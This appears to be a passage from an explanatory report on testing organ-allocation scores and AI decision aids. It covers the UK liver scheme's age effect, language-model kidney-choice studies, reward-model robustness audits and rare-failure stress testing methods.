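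Two paired tests would have exposed the age effect before launch. The first varies a patient's age from 25 to 70 while keeping the blood results fixed. The Edinburgh analysis only approximates this test because it compared groups with different mixtures of disease, but the score rose with age across the whole sample (correlation 0.45). The second is a directional test on two patients who will almost certainly survive for five years after a transplant. Doctors expect one to live for 10 years and the other for 30, but the score counts five years for both, so it fails if the rules require a higher score for more years gained.

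A trade-off test would have shown the size of the effect in terms that doctors use. In the Edinburgh analysis, older patients with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the waiting list, could score high enough to make an offer likely, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the *Financial Times* that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill. His claim is stronger than the Edinburgh results, which don't show that priority was impossible for all young patients.

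Whether the sweep counts as a failure depends on the aim the designers had written down. A score that rises with age may be appropriate if the aim was to prevent deaths within five years, but not if it was to gain as many years of life as possible. Narayanan and colleagues quote a patient group that objected to the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began, arguing that it understated the gain for younger people. The developers had chosen five years because longer follow-up wasn't readily available.

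These tests don't require the formula. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, discovered the effect of age with an online calculator that a surgeon and his team had built. PSC Support and the other charities asked NHS Blood and Transplant to submit the algorithm to peer review, present it transparently and reconsider its age weighting. They also wanted it to include quality of life, which the score leaves out. Two patients with the same predicted survival get the same score even if one is too ill to work or sleep. A directional test of quality of life would therefore show no change in the score, although the charities think there should be one.

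### The dispute over deaths on the waiting list

Allen, Taylor and colleagues, who developed the scheme, judge it by its results in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. They first used registrations that the models had not seen to simulate ranking patients by need alone, by survival after transplant alone, and by the difference between the two. They chose the difference after counting deaths on the waiting list and years of life. In the scheme's first two years, deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after transplant did not get worse.

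This reply is serious because a score that fails a paired test may still save more lives than the system it replaced. Narayanan and colleagues accept that this score did, but they doubt that its use of predicted benefit was the reason. The UK replaced regional allocation with a national list at the same time, which would have helped the sickest patients in badly served regions under almost any score. They also point out that survival after transplant hardly affects the ranking, so any gain from the score itself probably comes from a better measure of need.

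The early improvement is also harder to see in later figures. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that 6 to 12 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. The pandemic affected some of those years, and neither set of figures separates the effect of the score from the effect of national sharing.

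A fall in total deaths also does not resolve the complaint about age. A death at 30 and a death at 65 count equally in that total, so it can fall while the number of years of life lost rises. The simulation by Allen and colleagues did count years of life. NHS Blood and Transplant could address the complaint by repeating that simulation with limits of five, ten and 15 years and reporting the years gained and lost in each age group.

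## Testing language models and reward models, whose weights are hidden

A patient could test the UK liver score with an online calculator because the score takes a fixed list of inputs and always gives the same output for the same patient. A language model takes free text and may answer the same question differently each time. None of its billions of internal numbers is labelled "urgency", so if the hospital wanted the model's advice on P and Q, it would have to infer the trade-off rate from the model's choices, as analysts do with people.

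### Recovering weights from choices

Hospital records may not separate the weights of two criteria that always rise together. A tester who invents the cases can make the criteria vary independently. The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw urgency, benefit and waiting time at random for both patients in, say, 1,400 pairs, and remove any patient who couldn't exist.
2. Put each pair to the model in a new conversation, choosing at random which patient comes first. Ask some of the pairs several times.
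3. Fit a logit model to 1,000 of the pairs, with an extra term b for any tendency to pick the patient listed first:

   Pr(first patient) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(first) − S(second) + b))

4. Use the fitted weights to predict the choices in the other 400 pairs.
5. If the predictions are good, repeat everything with other wordings and settings and compare the trade-off rates.

The less consistent a model's answers are, the less accurately any predictor can match them. Suppose the weights predict 72 percent of the held-out choices. If the model's two answers to the same pair agree only 60 percent of the time, the formula used earlier for people's repeated judgements puts the limit for any predictor at about 72 percent, so the weighted sum does as well as any predictor could. If the two answers agree 96 percent of the time, the limit is about 98 percent, and the model is following some rule quite steadily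 that the weighted sum doesn't describe. The tester can try thresholds, or weights that depend on the case. If these don't predict new choices either, the tester has found no stable weighting and shouldn't report one, however small the standard errors of the fitted coefficients.

Very steady answers cause a different problem. If a weighted sum reproduces every choice, doubling all the weights makes the observed choices even more probable, so the logit fit has no finite solution. Software then fails or returns weights that depend on its built-in penalty. The choices still limit the ratios between the weights, as the committee's answers about pairs of patients did.

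### Language models choosing between kidney patients

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The researchers took 14 pairs of patients from an earlier human survey, with each patient described by age, drinks per day and number of dependants. Each model answered all 14 in one conversation, and the researchers repeated this 60 times. Across the pairs, 17.3 percent of human answers went against the majority. For the eight models listed, the figure ranged from 0.2 percent for Llama 3.3 70B to 6.2 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

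The human figure measures disagreement between people, while each model's figure measures variation among its own repeated answers. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would query the same model repeatedly, so the relevant measure is the spread of that model's answers. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the models are steadier than one person would be. Nine of the 14 pairs differ in a single attribute, and a person who repeated the survey 60 times might rarely change their answers on those either. Because so many pairs differ in only one attribute, the set also provides little evidence about trade-off rates.

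Even repeatable answers could depend on irrelevant details. Only 2 percent of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers differed from its majority answer, but its preferred patient changed in 43 percent of the pairs when the questions came in a different order. Claude 3.5 Haiku's preferred patient changed in 36 percent of the pairs when the second patient was described first. Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferred patient never changed. Nearly all the changes occurred in pairs where the patients had different numbers of dependants, so several models gave repeatable answers on that attribute without having a stable weight for it.

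The researchers also varied the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's output is. In six models, the answers to two of the 14 pairs reversed almost completely when the temperature fell from 1 to 0, and did the same when it rose from 1 to 2. Randomness alone is unlikely to cause this. A difference in how the researchers set up the two batches of runs seems a likelier cause, and anyone repeating the study should check for one.

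To learn more about the models' priorities, the researchers asked 30 simulated participants per model to judge every pair of the eight fictional patients from the survey by Freedman and colleagues. The models agreed with people about the top two and bottom two patients. For the middle four, people generally put age before drinking habits, while many of the models put drinking first. Both DeepSeek models ranked all four younger patients above all four older ones, whereas people made exceptions, for example when the younger patient drank heavily and had had cancer.

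The published win rates show that even DeepSeek-R1 didn't always choose a younger patient over an older one. If it had, the four older patients would have won only the contests among themselves, and their win rates would add up to 86 percent. They add up to 94 percent, so the model chose the older patient in roughly 4 percent of the pairs that included one older and one younger patient.

Even an absolute priority would not determine the weights, because many weightings put these eight patients in the same order. For example, (0.55, 0.27, 0.18) and (0.9, 0.06, 0.04) both rank them by age, then drinking, then health, but the trade-off rate between age and drinking is about 2 in the first and 15 in the second. To estimate the rate, a tester needs patients of many ages, not just 30 and 70.

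The order of priorities also changed with the procedure. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking first when they worked through the whole list of pairs in one conversation, but put age first when each pair came in a fresh conversation. A hospital's conclusion about which factor these models prioritize would therefore have depended on which procedure it used.

Dickerson and colleagues then used the kidney pairs from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, some uncontroversial and some known to divide people. The models matched people closely on the uncontroversial pairs but often chose differently from the human majority on the others. The models gave relatively more weight than people did to years of life gained and working hours after the transplant, and relatively less to waiting time and obesity.

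The researchers ran the fit-and-predict test on people's choices. They fitted models to the first 30 answers from each of 132 people and predicted the last ten. A decision tree predicted 77.6 percent correctly and a small neural network 76.6 percent. Qwen 3 14B, a language model, predicted 76.7 percent correctly after training on the same answers, up from 58.0 percent before. Three such different methods reached about the same accuracy, so the limit probably comes from how much people disagree. The test didn't measure how well these methods predict answers from new people. A tester can split a language model's own choices in the same way.

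### When models choose at random

Dickerson and colleagues also let the models answer "flip a coin". People chose this option regularly, but the models hardly ever did, even when the researchers replaced it with alternatives such as "Both patients are too similar" or "I need more information".

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, August 2026) found the reverse. The study tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Seven of them ran both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, making 19 configurations with ten sessions each per condition. In the main scenario, patient A has no harmful habit. Patient B drank heavily, took drugs or smoked, but has stopped and has the same prospects as A. The possible answers were A, B and "decide randomly". People chose A 67.6 percent of the time,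 while the models chose to decide randomly 82.6 percent of the time.

The models rated the responsibility of patients like B for their own habits at 4.43 on a five-point scale, and people rated it at 4.42. But the models rated the unfairness of allocating the kidney on that basis at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, while people rated it at 3.9. As a term in a decision score, responsibility had a weight close to zero in most configurations. The weight also depended on the case. The models chose A in 24.2 percent of trials when the patients had known the risks of the habit and in 7.5 percent when they had neither known nor had easy access to the information, while people's answers hardly varied.

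Hosseini and colleagues attribute the conflict with the earlier study to the different scenarios. Patients in the earlier study differed in age, health or dependants, which many people accept as grounds for choosing, while patients in the new study differed only in past behaviour. This explanation is plausible, but the new study also used newer models, and only Llama 3.3 70B appeared in both. Testing the newer models on the earlier pairs of patients would show whether the scenarios or the models account for the conflict.

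To see whether the label mattered, they reworded the third option for five of the models:

| Label of the third option | Share of trials in which the models chose it |
|---|---|
| Decide randomly | 79.3% |
| Leave it to chance | 77.8% |
| Flip a coin | 73.5% |
| Decline to choose | 59.1% |

The format of the conversation mattered about as much as the largest change of label. Asking each question in a separate conversation reduced random choices across all 19 configurations from 83 to 64 percent. The reasoning mode also mattered for some models. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, chose A in 32.8 percent of trials with it off and in 1.7 percent with it on. A hospital should therefore validate the exact configuration it will use, including the prompt and the reasoning setting, and repeat the tests if it changes either.

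The researchers also examined the written reasoning of five configurations. In 279 trials, a model rated the patient highly responsible but still chose at random, and 97 percent of the explanations in those trials both acknowledged the responsibility and appealed to fairness. This is weaker evidence than the choices, because the researchers classified the explanations by keyword search and a written justification may not describe what produced the answer.

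Random answers also make weights harder to fit. Suppose a model decides randomly in 80 of 100 trials, picks the patient without the habit in 18 and picks the other patient in 2. Discarding the random answers gives a 90 percent preference for the patient without the habit, which in a logit model means a score gap of ln(90/10) ≈ 2.20. Counting each random answer as half a choice for each patient gives 58 percent, a gap of ln(58/42) ≈ 0.32, which makes the weight about one seventh as large. The second method fits what would happen in use, because a coin would decide those 80 cases.

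### How the way of asking changes the result

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured the same kind of effect across 24 language models. They compared each model's *stated preferences*, the values it ranks higher when asked in general terms, with its *revealed preferences*, the values its choices favour in concrete situations. For stated preferences, they asked which of two values should take priority, for every pair among 16 values such as truthfulness and privacy, in five wordings. For revealed preferences, they used 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions supported by different values. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two resulting rankings of values.

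They did this under three sets of rules. When the models had to pick a side in both the general questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When the models could also answer "equal" or "it depends" to the general questions, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation rose markedly, from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B. When the models could answer neutrally in the dilemmas as well, many correlations fell to around zero or below.

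Nothing changed in the dilemmas between the first and second sets of rules, so the whole improvement came from the questionnaire, which no longer forced an answer where the model had no firm one. The collapse under the third set has a similar explanation. Many models answered neutrally in most of the dilemmas, and a model that does so 99 percent of the time leaves only 30 usable choices out of 3,000 for ranking 16 values. A correlation near zero then reflects a lack of data and doesn't show that the model acts against its stated values.

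Even a general conclusion about language models can depend on the rules. Mahajan and colleagues checked whether more capable models act more in line with their stated values, using the 16 models with a published capability score. The rank correlation between capability and agreement was −0.2 under the first set of rules, 0.58 under the second and −0.04 under the third. Only the second was statistically significant. A team that had tried only the second set would have reported that more capable models act more in line with their stated values, a pattern not found under either of the other sets.

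A single test in a single format therefore can't establish a model's weights. The hospital should test in the format its staff will use, including neutral answers, and report how often the model gives them. It should then repeat the test in at least one other format and drop any conclusion that changes. Writing the desired weights into the prompt doesn't replace this testing. When the researchers gave each model its own stated ranking and told it to follow that ranking strictly, agreement rarely improved, and it fell in all the Claude models. They ran every test at temperature 0, so the study doesn't measure how much answers vary between runs.

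### Outcome consistency

To measure that variation, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define *outcome consistency*. The tester runs each of T tasks several times and records the success rate p on each. The measure is the average

C = (1/T) · Σₜ (2pₜ − 1)²

If a model succeeds on a task with probability p, the task scores (2p − 1)², so a 90 percent success rate gives (1.8 − 1)² = 0.64. The formula rescales the chance that two runs have the same result, p² + (1 − p)², so that a task scores 0 if the model succeeds half the time and 1 if it always gets the same result.

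| Success rate p | Chance that two runs agree | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 0.9 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0.7 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 100% | 1 |

A task that the model fails every time therefore scores as perfectly consistent. The measure excludes accuracy by design, so a tester has to report accuracy as well. Two models can each succeed in 90 percent of runs and still differ greatly in consistency. A model that fails one run in ten on every task scores 0.64, while a model that always fails the same tenth of the tasks and always passes the rest scores 1. Users of the second model can learn which tasks not to give it.

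A small number of runs makes the score too high on average. With K runs per task, the expected score is the true score C plus (1 − C)/K. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, a task with p = 0.9 scores 0.712 on average instead of 0.64, and a task with p = 0.5 scores 0.2 instead of 0. The tester can correct the average score by multiplying it by K, subtracting 1 and dividing the result by K − 1. Older figures may also be wrong because an early preprint of the paper misstated the calculation.

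The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. Even the newest models had only modest outcome consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, so much of the variation came from other sources, such as rounding differences on busy servers. A hospital therefore can't assume that a temperature of zero makes a model repeatable.

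The formula treats p and 1 − p alike, so it also works for choices with no correct answer if p is the share of runs in which the model picks the first patient. DeepSeek-R1's published answers to the 14 kidney pairs average 0.87. On one pair, a 32-year-old with two dependants against an 18-year-old with none, the score is 0.09, because the model picked the younger patient in 65 percent of runs. The average hides close pairs like this one because most of the pairs are easy. High outcome consistency is also no evidence that a model would pass an invariance test. Gemini 2.0 Flash averages 0.93 on the same 14 pairs, although reordering the questions changed its preferred patient in 43 percent of them.

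### Testing whether irrelevant changes weaken a reward model

A reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time, so rerunning it reveals little and the tester has to change the text. Suppose a reward model scores a preferred answer 2.0 and a rejected one 1.0. The logit formula converts this gap into a confidence of σ(1.0) ≈ 0.73 in the preferred answer. If a few typing errors in the user's question change the scores to 1.6 and 1.1, the confidence falls to σ(0.5) ≈ 0.62. The model still ranks the answers correctly, so an accuracy test would show no change.

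Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Auditor*, turn this comparison into a statistical test. They apply one kind of change, such as typing errors or a different format, to a whole set of answer pairs and calculate the fall in confidence ΔM for each pair. From the mean and standard deviation (sd) of the falls over N pairs they compute

d = mean(ΔM) / sd(ΔM) and t = d · √N

Here d is the effect size (Cohen's d), and t measures the strength of the evidence. If the change had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore flips the signs of the differences at random many times and recalculates t each time. The p-value is the share of these recalculated values that are at least as large as the original t.

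The model fails if the p-value is below a chosen level, such as 0.05, and d exceeds a margin that the user sets in advance. Both conditions are necessary. With d = 0.02 and 10,000 pairs, t is 2, so the result is statistically significant but the effect is trivial. With d = 0.2 and only 25 pairs, t is 1, and the apparent weakness could easily be due to chance.

Zang and colleagues audit each model under ten kinds of change. Even if a model had no weakness, ten independent tests at the 0.05 level would give at least one false alarm 40 percent of the time. They therefore use a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the weaknesses reported. They also report that the weaknesses they found affected language models trained with these reward models.

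Using d as the effect size has a drawback, because d depends on how uniform a fall in confidence is as well as how large. Suppose one change lowers confidence by 0.01 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.005. Its d is 2, although hardly any preference is likely to reverse. Another change cuts confidence from 0.9 to 0.1 in 5 percent of pairs and leaves the rest alone. The average fall is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.174 and d is only 0.23. With a margin of 0.5, the model would fail on the first change and pass on the second, which reverses one preference in 20. The paper's definition of a suitable model instead sets the margin as a fall in average confidence, which would at least rank the second change as worse. A tester should report the average fall and the share of reversed preferences alongside d.

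### When an irrelevant change alters the meaning

All these tests assume that the change is irrelevant, but sometimes it isn't. A typing error in a drug dose changes the question. A translation can make a good answer worse, and a reward model should then become less confident in it. *Reward Auditor* counts every fall in confidence as a weakness, so its results depend on the assumption that people would still prefer the same answer after the change.

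The studies differ in how well they control for the effect of wording. Hosseini and colleagues compared several labels and found that the three describing an equal chance gave similar results, while "decline to choose" gave a lower figure. That difference isn't a failure of invariance, because declining has a different meaning: it leaves the kidney unallocated. Mahajan and colleagues combined five wordings that all asked for a general priority, so no single phrase could decide the ranking. Dickerson and colleagues offered alternatives to the coin flip that clearly differ in meaning. Their results show that the models rarely chose any form of indecision, but they don't show that wording made no difference.

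Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, divided the accuracy on the paraphrases by the original accuracy, and capped the ratio at 1. If some paraphrases left out a detail, the model's score would drop because of a fault in the test. The ratio can also hide instability. If a model solves 80 of 100 tasks, then after paraphrasing fails ten of those and solves ten others, its ratio is 1 even though a fifth of its results changed. Comparing results task by task would reveal these changes.

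The tester can check whether a change affects which answer is better by showing people some pairs twice, a few days apart, with the change applied to half of the pairs the second time. The unchanged half shows how often people switch their preference anyway. If they switch on 20 percent of the unchanged pairs and 21 percent of the changed ones, the change is probably harmless. If they switch on 35 percent of the changed pairs, the change often alters which answer is better, and the tester should remove or rewrite those pairs before blaming the model.

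This check is hardly needed for swapping the two patients, reordering a list of separate questions or starting a new conversation, because none of these alters the facts of a case. These changes are also easy to make, and they were enough to reverse the priorities of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, so a tester should try them before any paraphrase.

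## Stress tests for rare, shifted and manipulated cases

Tests that change one detail at a time can miss failures that occur only when several unusual conditions coincide, such as when a patient is very sick and their blood results are also wrong. A *stress test* checks a system on conditions chosen to be harder or rarer than those in its data. There are endless such conditions, so the tester first has to decide which ones to try.

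### Choosing conditions from a list of hazards

Engineers of safety-critical systems start by considering what could go wrong. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists hazard and risk analysis and *failure mode and effect analysis* among their basic tools. In the latter, a team asks how each part of a system could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. For the invented organ score, the parts include the laboratory, the record form, the weights, the waiting list and the doctors who supply the information.

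| Hazard | Stress condition | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| A result is missing | Delete each input in turn, then likely pairs | The software fills the gap without a warning and the patient's rank changes |
| A result has the wrong unit or belongs to someone else | Convert or swap inputs as the mistake would | The software accepts an impossible value |
| The hospital starts to treat a new group of patients | Raise that group's share of the test cases | The error rate passes an agreed limit |
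| Several criteria are extreme at once | Score patients at the corners of the possible range | The ranking breaks one of the committee's rules |
| Each decision changes who is on the list | Simulate several years of decisions | Deaths or waits rise in some group |
| Doctors or patients respond to the score | Move each input as far as someone could without a change in health | The patient overtakes someone with a stronger claim |

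The team should fill in the last column before it runs any test, for the same reason that a committee should decide in advance which features may affect the weights.

*Missing inputs.* Suppose Q's expected benefit of 0.9 is missing from the record. Q's score falls from 0.58 to 0.31 if the software enters zero, or to 0.49 if it enters an average of 0.6. In both cases P gets the organ with a score of 0.57, and nobody sees an error message. Showing the range of scores Q could have, from 0.31 to 0.61, would be safer. P's score lies inside that range, so staff would know that the missing result could decide the case.

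*Wrong inputs.* The original MELD formula uses creatinine in milligrams per decilitre, but many countries report it in micromoles per litre, which makes the number 88.4 times larger. Entering the micromole value by mistake would add 9.57 · ln(88.4) ≈ 43 points, unless the software limits the input.

A change in the mix of cases can raise the overall error rate even if the function stays the same. Suppose a function makes errors on 4 percent of ordinary pairs and 20 percent of pairs that involve a rare disease. If the rare disease appears in 5 percent of pairs, the overall error rate is 4.8 percent. If the hospital becomes a specialist centre and that share rises to 40 percent, the error rate rises to 10.4 percent. The tester can calculate this from existing results, but a random test set of 500 pairs would contain only about 25 of the rare kind, so the 20 percent estimate would have a standard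 error of 8 percentage points. The tester should therefore collect extra rare cases. The calculation also assumes that the error rate within each group stays the same in the new setting. Only external validation can check this assumption, and it may well fail for underspecified models.

*Combinations of extremes.* Ten inputs, each set to a low, typical or high value, can be combined in 59,049 ways. A tester who can't run them all can still cover every pair of extremes in at most 180 tests.

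The old US Lung Allocation Score shows how errors can add up among extreme cases. Shin, Tunc and colleagues (2026), in *A comprehensive simulation framework for evaluating U.S. lung allocation policies*, give its formula:

LAS = 100 · (T − 2W + 730) / 1095

T is the patient's expected number of days alive in the year after a transplant, and W is the expected number in the next year without one. According to cited research, the score underestimated W for high-risk patients and overestimated T for patients with the highest scores. Both errors raise the score. A patient with both errors, each of 30 days, would gain 100 · (30 + 60)/1095 ≈ 8.2 points. An average over all patients would largely hide these errors, because most patients are not at these extremes.

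### Simulating the whole system over time

Comparing two patients at a time doesn't show how an allocation rule affects later patients. Suppose a hospital receives one organ and two new patients each month. A patient gains ten years of life from a transplant on arrival, gains six after a three-month wait, and dies after four months without one. In any single month, it seems right to give the organ to a patient who has waited three months, because a new arrival can still wait. If the hospital always does this, its 12 organs a year add 72 years of life, whereas always choosing a new arrival would add 120. Under either rule, 12 patients a year die without a transplant, because the number of organs is the same. The hospital may still have good reasons to put the most urgent patient first, but tests on pairs of patients would not reveal this difference in years of life.

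A *discrete-event simulation* moves from one event to the next: a patient joins the list, a patient's health changes, or an organ arrives. When an organ arrives, the simulation ranks the patients, offers the organ to each in turn until someone accepts, and removes that patient from the list. It then continues with the updated list and records deaths, waiting times and unused organs.

Shin and colleagues built such a model of US lung allocation, with separate modules for patients' health, the allocation rules and hospitals' decisions to accept an offer. The older official simulator was last updated in 2015, and users can't change its internal rules much. The new model closely matches national data from 2017 to 2019, before the current lung score existed. This is good evidence that the model reproduces the old system, but weaker evidence that it can predict the effects of a new one.

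*A discrete time simulation model for kidney allocation in Germany* follows the same order. The model's developers used more than 35,000 entries from the national transplant registry and first compared 11 simulated years with what had happened. The simulation reproduced the size of the waiting list, the transplant rate and the number of patients who left the list, apart from some distortion in the first two years. After this check, they simulated removing the special programme for older patients, and patients over 65 waited longer and left the list more often.

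A simulator that matches past data can still make wrong forecasts, because people may behave differently under new rules. The US liver simulator uses past data to predict whether a hospital will accept an organ. *Heterogeneous donor circles for fair liver transplant allocation* points out that these data come from a time when fewer livers were shared over long distances and distance affected acceptance more. A policy that sends livers further could change hospitals' acceptance habits. Shin and colleagues note an unintended effect in lung allocation, where the first weights of the current score disadvantaged candidates with blood type O. A tester should run the simulation under several assumptions about acceptance and check whether the preferred weights remain the best.

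### Three ways to search for failures

Hazard lists depend on the imagination of the people who write them. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, review algorithms that search for failures automatically. They have cars and aircraft in mind, but the algorithms need only the ability to run a system and observe the result, so they also work on a decision score. A *disturbance* x is anything in the environment that the tester can vary, and p(x) is its probability density in real use. The survey sets out three tasks:

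- *Falsification*: find any x that makes the system fail.
- *Most-likely failure analysis*: among all x that make the system fail, find the one with the highest p(x).
- *Failure probability estimation*: calculate the probability that an x drawn from p makes the system fail.

Suppose patient J has an urgency of 0.9, a benefit of 0.8 and a waiting time of 0.1, and patient K has 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, J scores 0.71 and K scores 0.51. The disturbances are errors in J's record, which follow independent normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.08 for urgency and 0.10 for benefit. The system fails if these errors lower J's score by more than 0.20, because K then gets the organ instead of J.

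| Errors that just cancel J's lead | Urgency too low by | Benefit too low by | Likelihood relative to the last row |
|---|---|---|---|
| In benefit alone | 0 | 0.67 | 1 in 1.5 million |
| In urgency alone | 0.40 | 0 | 1 in 90 |
| In both | 0.256 | 0.24 | 1 |

Falsification could return a failure close to any of these rows. Most-likely failure analysis would return the last one, in which both errors are moderate. The tester can find that failure by algebra when the score is a single weighted sum, but usually needs a search when the weights vary by case or the test simulates a whole waiting list.

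*Simulated annealing* is a falsification method that needs a cost function c(x) to measure how far the system is from failing. Here c(x) is J's lead over K, and a negative value is a failure.

1. Start with some x, for instance no errors, which costs 0.20.
2. Change x slightly at random to get x′, and calculate c(x′).
3. If c(x′) is below zero, stop and report x′.
4. If the cost has fallen, move to x′. If it has risen, move there anyway with probability e^(−β(c(x′) − c(x))). Otherwise stay at x.
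5. Repeat from step 2, raising β over time so that the search accepts fewer costly moves.

With β = 50, the search accepts a 0.02 increase in the cost function 37 percent of the time. This lets it leave points where every small change makes the system safer but some larger change would lead to a failure.

*Adaptive stress testing* looks for the most likely failure when disturbances come one after another, such as weekly errors in J's blood results.

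1. Start the simulation at time 1.
2. At each time t, let a learning algorithm choose a disturbance x_t, and give it a reward of log p(x_t | s_t), where s_t is the current state of the simulation.
3. End the run when the system fails or the time is up. If the system hasn't failed, subtract a large penalty.
4. Let the algorithm adjust its choices towards a higher total reward, and repeat.

The sum of these logarithms is the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so if the penalty is large enough, the run with the highest total is the most likely failure. The algorithm doesn't need access to the simulator's state. According to the Stanford AI Lab, researchers found failures in an aircraft collision avoidance system by controlling only the simulator's random seed. An outside tester could examine a proprietary score this way without learning its formula.

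### Estimating a rare failure

The error in J's score has a standard deviation of √((0.5 · 0.08)² + (0.3 · 0.10)²) = 0.05, so J's lead of 0.20 is four standard deviations. Let x now be the amount by which the errors lower J's score, in units of 0.05. Then x follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when x exceeds 4. The probability P of this is about 0.0000317.

Someone who didn't know the failure probability P could estimate it by simulating N records and counting the failures. The relative error of this estimate is √((1 − P)/(NP)), so reaching 10 percent takes about 3.2 million records, of which only about 100 fail.

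*Importance sampling* draws x from another distribution q, under which failures are common, and corrects for the change:

estimate = (1/N) · Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] · [run i fails]

The last bracket equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If q is a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, about half of the runs fail. The weight p(x)/q(x) is e^(8 − 4x), so a failure at x = 4 counts as 0.00034 and one at x = 5 as 0.000006. The average squared contribution of a run is e¹⁶ · Pr(x > 8), or about 5.5P². Subtracting P² gives a variance of 4.5P² per run, so the relative error is √(4.5/N). Reducing it to 10 percent takes about 450 runs. Plain simulation needs about 7,000 times as many.

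In practice nobody knows in advance where to centre q. The *cross-entropy method* learns this in stages.

1. Start with q equal to p.
2. Draw a large sample from q and find the 10 percent of runs that came closest to failing or failed.
3. Refit q to these runs, weighting each by p(x)/q(x). If more than 10 percent of the runs failed, use all the failures.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until q is fitted to actual failures.
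5. Draw a fresh sample from the final q and calculate the estimate.

In the example, if the tester refits only the mean, it moves from 0 to 1.76, then 3.32, then 4.23. The final distribution is about as efficient as one with a mean of 4.

The method can badly underestimate the failure probability when there is a second way to fail. Suppose the software also rejects J's record as implausible if the errors raise J's score by more than three standard deviations, so J also loses the organ when x is below −3. The true failure probability is then 0.00138. But a normal distribution with mean 4 produces a value below −3 only about once in a trillion draws, so the 450 runs would again give about 0.00003, with an apparent error of 10 percent. The true probability is 44 times higher.

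Corso and colleagues give the rule that q must be above zero wherever a failure is possible. A normal distribution is above zero everywhere, so the estimate here is still correct on average over endless repetitions. But that average depends on runs at x = −3, which would each have a weight of e²⁰, or about 485 million, and which in practice nobody will ever see. The rule is therefore too weak a safeguard, and the reported error can't reveal the problem because it comes from the same sample.

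Adding some plain simulation helps. In 3,000 ordinary runs, the tester would have a 98 percent chance of seeing at least one failure if the true failure rate were 0.00138, but only a 9 percent chance if it were 0.00003. The tester can also run several falsification searches from different starting points and sample around every kind of failure they find. These methods don't prove that no other kind exists. The Stanford AI Lab lists as an open question how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when a search has found no failure.

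*Algorithms for Validation* (MIT Press, 2026), a textbook due in November, adds methods that can sometimes give such a proof, including formal verification, which the survey leaves out. According to Penguin Random House, the book puts sampling and formal methods into one framework, covers explainability and the monitoring of systems in use, and supplies code. Its formal methods include *reachability analysis*, which calculates every result a system could produce from a given range of inputs. If J's urgency can be wrong by at most 0.10 and J's benefit by at most 0.15, the score can fall by at most 0.05 + 0.045 = 0.095. This proves, without simulation, that J keeps the organ for any errors within those limits. The hospital would also need a monitor that flags results outside them.

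### Deciding whether a failure matters

A search for failures can return cases that will never happen. The tester should first discard impossible cases, or build limits into the search that exclude them. Corso and colleagues mention a driving study that kept its search realistic by penalising simulated road users for breaking traffic rules. For patient data, a clinician can specify which blood results can occur together.

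For the rest, the tester should multiply the failure probability by the number of decisions and consider the harm from a failure. If a national service makes 10,000 decisions a year like the one between J and K, a failure probability of 0.00003 means one wrong decision about every three years. The service might accept that if it can correct the mistake before surgery, but not if the mistake would kill someone.

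The disturbance model needs as much scrutiny as the score. The failure probability of 0.00003 holds only if errors in urgency and benefit are unrelated, but one mislabelled blood sample could distort both. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the standard deviation of J's score rises from 0.05 to 0.061 and the failure probability rises to 0.0005, which would mean about five wrong decisions a year for the service. Rare-event estimates are very sensitive to such assumptions, and ordinary records contain few of the large errors that could confirm them. The team should report the estimate under several disturbance models and search past error reports for cases that resemble the most likely failure.

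A probability model is of little use when someone gains from the failure. A doctor who wants an organ for a patient has a reason to choose entries that earn points, so an entry that was rare in past records can become common once people learn its effect on the score.

### When doctors adapt to the rules

US heart allocation is a documented case, though it uses priority tiers and not a learned score. In October 2018 the transplant network replaced three tiers with six and placed patients on temporary circulatory support, such as a balloon pump in the aorta, ahead of stable patients with a long-term implanted pump. *Bridging Over Troubled Waters* (James and Smith, 2024) reports that the share of transplant patients who had been on temporary support rose from 13.5 to 44.5 percent, while the share with an implanted pump fell from 41.8 to 21.2 percent. The use of balloon pumps before a transplant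 more than tripled.

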